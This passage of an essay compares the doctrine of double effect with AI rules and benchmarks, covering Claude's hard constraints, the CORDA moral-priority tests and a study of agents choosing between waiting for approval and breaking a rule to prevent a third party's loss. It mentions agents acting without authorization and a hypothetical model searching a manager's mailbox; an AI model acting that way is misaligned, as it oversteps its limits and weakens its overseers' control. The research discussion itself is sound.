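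The constitution adds hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons. These resemble the absolute prohibitions of traditional Catholic teaching, but they depend on the kind of act rather than on whether the harm is a goal, a means or a byproduct. Suppose Claude knew that a detailed answer to a biology student would also enable an attack. The help to the attacker would be a byproduct of teaching, so under double effect Claude would ask whether the lesson was important enough to justify the harm. Under the hard constraint, Claude would refuse without asking that question.

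### Do language models judge means differently from byproducts?

Agents that follow written rules still have to interpret them, so it is useful to know whether the models already treat harmful means as worse than harmful side effects. *CORDA* (2026) gives models a ranking of moral priorities and tests whether they follow it in different dilemmas. In the Switch variant, they can follow the ranking by pulling a lever that causes harm indirectly, while the Transplant variant requires a more direct act of harm. The models followed the ranking more readily in Switch and tended to abandon it when it required them to minimize total harm by harming someone directly.

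This fits the doctrine of double effect, because the usual transplant case uses one person's body as a source of organs for others, but it also fits other explanations. The two variants differ both in how direct the harm is and in whether it is a means, and Feltz and May found that physical contact greatly enlarges the same gap in people's judgments. *CORDA* suggests that models may be relying on a trained reaction to anything that looks like harm. Comparing Thomson's Loop case with its boulder version would be a better test, since the two look almost the same but differ in whether the rescue requires the victim.

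A model's explanations are weaker evidence than its choices. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models justify their answers to dilemmas, without marking any answer as correct. It notes that a model reasoning from rules may distinguish redirecting a threat from using an innocent person as a means. But it warns that a model's sophisticated moral reasoning may reflect skill with the language of rights and principles. A model trained on a lot of moral philosophy could explain the distinction well and still search the manager's mailbox.

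A model may also avoid harmful acts mainly because they break rules. In most tests the permitted action is also the less harmful one, so a model that follows rules would behave the same way as one that avoids harm. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates the two with 264 scenarios in which an agent needs approval before it acts, but waiting for approval will let a third party suffer a loss. The agent can keep the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, who won't respond in time. It gains nothing by breaking the rule. The researchers kept a scenario only if two language models from different companies agreed that keeping the rule was the more compliant choice and also answered the question about harm as the design required.

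 That meant agreeing that keeping the rule was also the choice more likely to hurt someone.

*Principled Under Pressure* reports that the models' restraint in these scenarios depended on the rule, not on the harm. Under double effect, the third party's loss would be a side effect of keeping the rule, and the agent would need a grave enough reason to allow it. A benchmark that counts unauthorized writes would give the agent a full score for waiting and would record collateral damage if it intervened to prevent the loss.
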